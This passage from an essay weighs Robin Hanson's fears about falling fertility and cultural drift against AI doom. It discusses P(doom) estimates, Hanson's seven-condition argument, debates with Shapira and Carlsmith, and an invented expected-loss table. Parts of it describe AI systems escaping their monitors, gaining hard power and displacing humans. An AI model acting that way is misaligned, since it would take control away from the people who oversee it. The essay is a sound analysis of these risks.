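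If AI does become that dominant, Hanson's forecast of an innovation pause fails for a simpler reason than the one Sumner gives. Machines would be producing the new technology whether fertility in 2100 was 0.8 or 3. Very low fertility might still be sad, or dangerous in other ways.

### Early AI need not be deadly AI

None of this shows that AI will kill anyone. Hanson could be wrong by 70 years about when human-level AI arrives and still be right that it will be safe, in which case its early arrival would be the best available news about falling fertility. Ranking AI as the greater danger also requires a reason to think that AI doom is reasonably likely. In their debate, Shapira put the probability of doom, or P(doom), at about 50 percent, and Hanson put it below 1 percent.

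Hanson gets his low estimate by breaking the AI doom scenario into seven conditions, all of which have to hold. For example, a system has to improve itself rapidly by orders of magnitude, acquire goals that conflict with human ones, and escape the people meant to monitor it and shut it down. If each condition has a 50 percent chance and all seven are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.5 to the seventh power, or about 0.8 percent.

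Shapira replied that the conditions aren't independent. If a system has become vastly more capable and has its own goals, monitors are also likely to miss it. If the first two conditions stay at 50 percent each, but each of the other five has a 90 percent chance once both hold, the total rises from Hanson's 0.8 percent to about 15 percent. These figures are invented, so they don't establish 15 percent, and Hanson's don't establish 0.8 percent either. But they show that multiplying seven moderate probabilities is a poor way to reach confidence unless there is good reason to think the conditions are independent.

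Behind the arithmetic, Hanson and Shapira disagree about where ability comes from. Hanson thinks humans succeeded mainly through culture, by copying, collecting and spreading innovations, and he doubts that any single mind can pull far ahead of the world around it. His main scenario still includes a jump in which the economy goes from doubling about every 15 years to doubling every two months, but he expects many AIs to share in that growth, compete with one another and live under laws, much as powerful corporations do now. Shapira thinks a single system could hold more ability than all of humanity, and that its parts would share discoveries in less than a millisecond. He points to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone, without the centuries of books and shared experience that human players rely on. He adds that corporations are only as clever as the people they employ.

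If Hanson is wrong about timing, his P(doom) should also be less secure. He based both conclusions on the view that intelligence is a large collection of small skills that accumulate slowly across a whole economy, which led him to expect a century of warning. If skills are accumulating much faster than he expected, there will be less time to notice a dangerous system and correct it. Similarly, Shapira said in a comment on his analysis that he would lower his own estimate if AI turned out to be 50 or more years from human ability, because research on controlling it would have longer to succeed.

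### The dispute over slowing AI

Hanson objects to slowing AI because it makes his deadline harder to meet. He objects for the same reason to regulatory obstacles to longer lives and artificial wombs, which he also counts among the possible escapes from low fertility. Shapira wants governments to treat AI as an emergency and coordinate a pause, although he thinks even that would probably gain only a few years.

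How long a pause would delay AI depends on how far away AI is. Suppose a pause sets AI back by five years of ordinary progress, and the economy follows Hanson's middle case. If AI would otherwise have arrived in the 2030s or 2040s, it arrives five years later, still before the decline. If it was 50 years away in 2024, it arrives about 15 years later, because some of the lost progress has to be made up in a shrinking economy. If it was 70 years away, the lost progress can't be made up until the economy recovers, centuries later. So Hanson's objection is strong on his own timeline but weak on the timelines that the evidence of 2026 supports. It would become strong again if temporary limits turned into decades of prohibition.

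People also dispute whether the extra years would do any good. When Hanson spoke to AI Impacts, he thought it was too early for safety work, and in the debate he repeated that people should wait until the problems are more concrete. That was a reasonable argument for spending little on safety in 2019, when researchers could only guess what advanced AI would look like, but it is a much weaker argument against a pause now that they have capable systems to study.

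## Which outcome would be worse

Someone who thinks AI doom is unlikely could still argue that it is a greater threat than falling fertility because it would do far more damage. That argument would be harder to make if falling fertility could also end in extinction.

### Extinction by too few births

In 2023, Hanson estimated on Overcoming Bias that humanity would die out in 1,660 years at 1.4 children per woman, or in 830 years at 1.0. He assumed 25-year generations and a replacement rate of two children per woman. With a replacement rate of 2.1, the times fall to about 1,420 and 780 years. If generations are also 30 years long, as Hanson assumes elsewhere, the times are about 1,700 and 930 years. The estimates are therefore fairly robust to these choices, but they assume that fertility stays equally low everywhere for all that time. At 1.4, the world population would fall to 100,000 after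 830 years, and there are already four times that many Amish. For humanity to die out this way, every group with large families would have to stop having them, and no new group with large families could appear. Hanson also thinks extinction is unlikely, but not so unlikely that people should ignore it.

Low fertility could do lasting harm long before that. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears (2023) calculate that if the whole world settled at a fertility rate like that of the United States, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, as few as in the ninth century. There have been about 120 billion human births so far, and on this path there would be fewer than 30 billion more. They worry that a few hundred million people might not survive a disaster that billions would.

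Geruso and Spears address longtermists, who give great weight to the far future because so many people could live in it. Longtermists mostly study sudden disasters, such as a pandemic, an asteroid or a lost war with AI. Geruso and Spears want them to study slow depopulation too. So a person can take falling fertility very seriously without ranking it above AI.

Several readers objected that the projection extends a recent trend for many times longer than it has lasted. They also thought AI could keep innovation going without population growth, and that conscious machines might count as population. Others expect evolution to reverse the decline. Now that contraception separates sex from childbearing, people who strongly want children will leave more descendants, and if that desire is partly inherited, it should spread. Jeff Kaufman considers this possibility in *Perpetually Declining Population?*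 but lists ways it could fail. For example, biology may have little influence on family size, or may mostly push people from no children to one. Geruso and Spears can also answer that a few centuries of low fertility would be enough to do the damage they describe. Israel is the only rich country where fertility is now above replacement.

### The culture Hanson expects to lose

Hanson mainly fears that other cultures will inherit the world after the innovation pause and discard much of what he values. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, the blogger Ivan asked him what would go wrong. Hanson called the Amish and Haredim good, reliable people, but said their cultures don't value open intellectual inquiry, which is what he values most in his own. He thinks democracy and gender equality are also at risk. Even songs and films might be discarded, much as Christians threw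 out Roman works they thought pagan.

Hanson came to see low fertility as a symptom of a broader problem, cultural drift, which he thinks explains why half a dozen cultural trends were all reducing births. Human groups copy behaviour from one another, and over time the groups whose norms work well grow at the expense of the others. This process still works quickly for things one person or firm can change alone, such as a business method. But a whole society shares its norms about marriage, schooling and careers, so bad ones disappear only if societies differ and the ones with bad norms lose out.

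Hanson told Ivan that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people living close to the edge of survival. Cultures often adopted harmful customs and were soon absorbed by their neighbours. Nation-building then reduced them to one or two hundred national cultures, and the world's elites have since merged into nearly a single culture. Wealth and peace now protect societies from their mistakes. Norms also have to adapt much faster, because the world economy doubles in under 20 years instead of about a thousand. Activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Differences in fertility still weed out bad norms, but this takes centuries.

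This would explain why fertility is falling in countries with very different incomes and policies. But it is a broad historical sketch, and when Ivan asked for a measure of cultural variety, Hanson said the difficulty was deciding how to weight each kind of difference. A reader of his blog also objected that modern culture can hardly be maladaptive when it has displaced nearly all its rivals. A culture can indeed spread by persuasion as well as by births, but only while somebody else is raising the children, and the groups still having many children are the best at resisting persuasion.

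### AIs as descendants

Hanson is much less troubled by AIs inheriting the world. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in Quillette, he calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean anything that codes for the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Companies are giving AIs human tendencies, including humour, friendship, a taste for art and a respect for law, so that they fit into human society. AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on.

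Hanson compares fear of AI to a ban on leaving Earth, which someone might propose because settlers in space would eventually outnumber and overpower everyone at home. He thinks such a ban would be a mistake because no rivals live in space now, and the people who might one day live there would be our descendants. The analogy is persuasive if the settlers would carry on what people on Earth care about, but whether AIs would do so is in dispute. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) rejects the word "literally" as a description of AIs as our descendants, and an AI certainly has no human DNA. How much of human culture would survive in AIs, and for how long, matters more than whether that word applies.

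In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson writes that human values have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy. He expects growth to speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which would make values change much faster too. People could then live to see descendants with strange values and far more power than they have, even if all those descendants were human. In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), he adds that descendants have always changed their values and eventually become able to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, who have still made great sacrifices to help them. He expects AIs to change their values and gain that power sooner. He thinks most complaints about AI, including those about lost jobs and an increasingly unnatural world, are really complaints about the future.

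But "sooner" matters a great deal to people alive now. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that people can accept each generation changing slightly, even if the changes eventually add up to something very strange. An abrupt takeover worried Aaronson more, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them. Hanson has admitted that fast change is dangerous even without a takeover. He hopes older minds could retire peacefully and live off their investments, but says nobody can be sure of that in a world that goes through a thousand years of cultural change every decade.

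### Competition as a cure for drift

Hanson also sees AI as a possible cure for cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he reasons that people could copy AIs faster than the economy grows, so if the law allowed it, AI wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running the AIs. AI cultures with bad norms would then fail quickly, as peasant cultures once did. He is less sure that AI cultures would be varied, since cheap communication would push AIs towards a single culture, while different groups might manage the arrival of AI in different ways. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he adds that people who would never let markets reshape their own family lives may be willing to let markets shape AIs. People could prevent this if they grew so fond of AIs that they protected them from competition, or so afraid of them that they forced them to keep human values.

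By the time Hanson wrote *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he thought human-level AI or brain emulation was the most likely way to fix drift, though he still expected both to arrive too late. One reader asked why anyone should want a world where everybody lives at subsistence when a slightly maladapted but comfortable one might be better. Hanson answered that nobody knows how to stay only slightly maladapted.

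However, the cure would apply to AI cultures, which Hanson expects to dominate the world quickly. It would not make human families larger or human norms healthier, so it would count as saving civilisation only for someone who is content for AIs to carry it on.

### A pause can end

Ivan's first reaction to Hanson's forecast was that it did not sound too bad, and was certainly better than extinction. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview, he points out that many of his most curious and open-minded friends come from families that recently left insular groups. He also suggests that institutions like monasteries could preserve truth-seeking through a dark age. Hanson's forecast offers another reason for hope, since he expects the new civilisation to grow rich, trade widely and eventually suffer from drift itself. Hanson thinks liberal values spread because liberal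 societies succeeded, so a second period of rapid innovation might well revive them.

Recovery isn't certain. Hanson has warned that people naturally resist change, so a culture of innovation "might be hard to restart" after a long absence. *Low Fertility is a Degrowth Paradise* also points out that a gentle decline may never alarm people enough to stop it. Even so, billions of people would live through the pause and each generation would have another chance to end it, whereas no recovery would be possible if AI killed everyone.

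An AI that took over might also preserve nothing that people value. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have human-like values from the claim that companies will train them to fit into the human economy. An employee can do a job well without sharing the employer's values. Carlsmith also doubts that laws would protect people once AIs held most of the hard power. He adds that if Hanson is right that human values would drift somewhere worthless even without AI, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want more control over it.

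Hanson mainly answers that such a takeover is very unlikely. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on another point, saying that AIs would have different interests and no particular reason to unite against humans, just as clever people have never united against everyone else. That makes a coordinated revolt less likely, but people could still lose out if AIs competed with one another for land and energy. When a reader raised this danger, Hanson replied that farmers never exterminated all foragers, and industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers. The reader answered that foragers survived mostly in places that farmers could not reach or did not want.

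He also understands survival more broadly than his critics do. He told Ivan that his priority is to avoid extinction and that "something goes on from us and continues", and AIs could be that something. People who fear AI see permanent disempowerment as a form of doom even if everyone survives, but Hanson sees it as what normally happens to ancestors. This difference explains much of their disagreement about how bad AI doom would be.

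### Is Hanson consistent?

Ivan asked Hanson why someone who welcomes AI descendants should mind so much about being replaced by the Amish. Hanson said nobody can stop all change, so people should choose the few things they care about most and attach them to something that will last. He would apply this to both cases. Modern people could found fertile subcultures that keep open inquiry. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* describes this idea, which comes from his essay *The Insular Fertile Future*. People could also work for the kind of AI future they prefer, but he thinks having no AIs at all is too much to ask.

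Hanson can prefer AIs as heirs without contradiction, because AIs built by people who prize inquiry may well do more of it than an Amish world would. But his objection to the Amish is that he dislikes some of their values. He can't object that they are maladapted, because by his own account they are winning. People who fear AI are making the same kind of objection, and they have more reason to worry, because an AI world might lack the families, friendship and laughter that an Amish world would certainly still have.

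Hanson's cure for drift makes it harder to say which outcome would be worse. The competition that is supposed to keep AI cultures healthy would also remove any human trait that didn't help AIs survive. He expects these cultures to move quickly away from human ones, so being made in the human image might protect human values only briefly. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson tells Mowshowitz that he would regret AI if he would have preferred humanity to live a while longer and then die out, though he finds such judgements very hard to make. A vastly uniform universe would disappoint him, but he expects complexity and variety, as in the living world. He accepts that some AI futures would be bad, but he thinks they are improbable and has a lower standard for a good one than most people would.

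In the forum thread *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, one contributor accepts that values would drift even with well-behaved AIs, but sees this as a reason to wait. Humanity has perhaps a billion years ahead, the contributor argues, so it could spend more than the next ten working out which changes it would welcome. Hanson replies, again in Lantz's paraphrase, that delay probably wouldn't help much, and that a world government strong enough to control change might keep humanity in the solar system until it decayed. That danger is real if control is permanent, but much smaller for a pause of a few decades.

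### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that losing the whole future is a loss of 100, and that an innovation pause has a 40 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 5. The expected loss from the pause is then 0.4 × 5 = 2. Suppose also that AI doom would cause a loss of 100 × (1 − s), where s is the share of the future's value that AI successors would provide. All these numbers are invented. The table shows the expected loss from AI doom, which can be compared with the expected loss of 2 from the pause.

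| P(doom) | AI successors worth nothing (s = 0) | Worth half (s = 0.5) | Worth nine-tenths (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 5 |

If P(doom) is 1 percent, the pause is the greater threat even to someone who sees no value in AI successors. At 10 percent, the pause is the greater threat only to someone who thinks AI successors would provide more than 80 percent of the future's value, and at 50 percent, more than 96 percent. Many people would never put the share that high, because killing everyone now alive would be a terrible harm however well the AIs did afterwards.

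The loss of 5 assigned to the pause may be too high. A pause of 250 years is 0.025 percent of a million-year future, so if delay were the only harm, the loss would be 0.025 and the expected loss 0.01. Every figure in the table is at least ten times that expected loss. For the loss to be near 5, the pause would have to do lasting damage, for instance by permanently ending open inquiry or by leaving too few people to survive a later disaster.

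The 40 percent chance also depends on the assumption that AI will probably arrive too late to prevent the pause. If the chance were 10 percent, the expected loss would fall from 2 to 0.5. A 1 percent chance of AI doom would then be the greater threat to anyone who thought AI successors were worth less than half as much as what they replaced.
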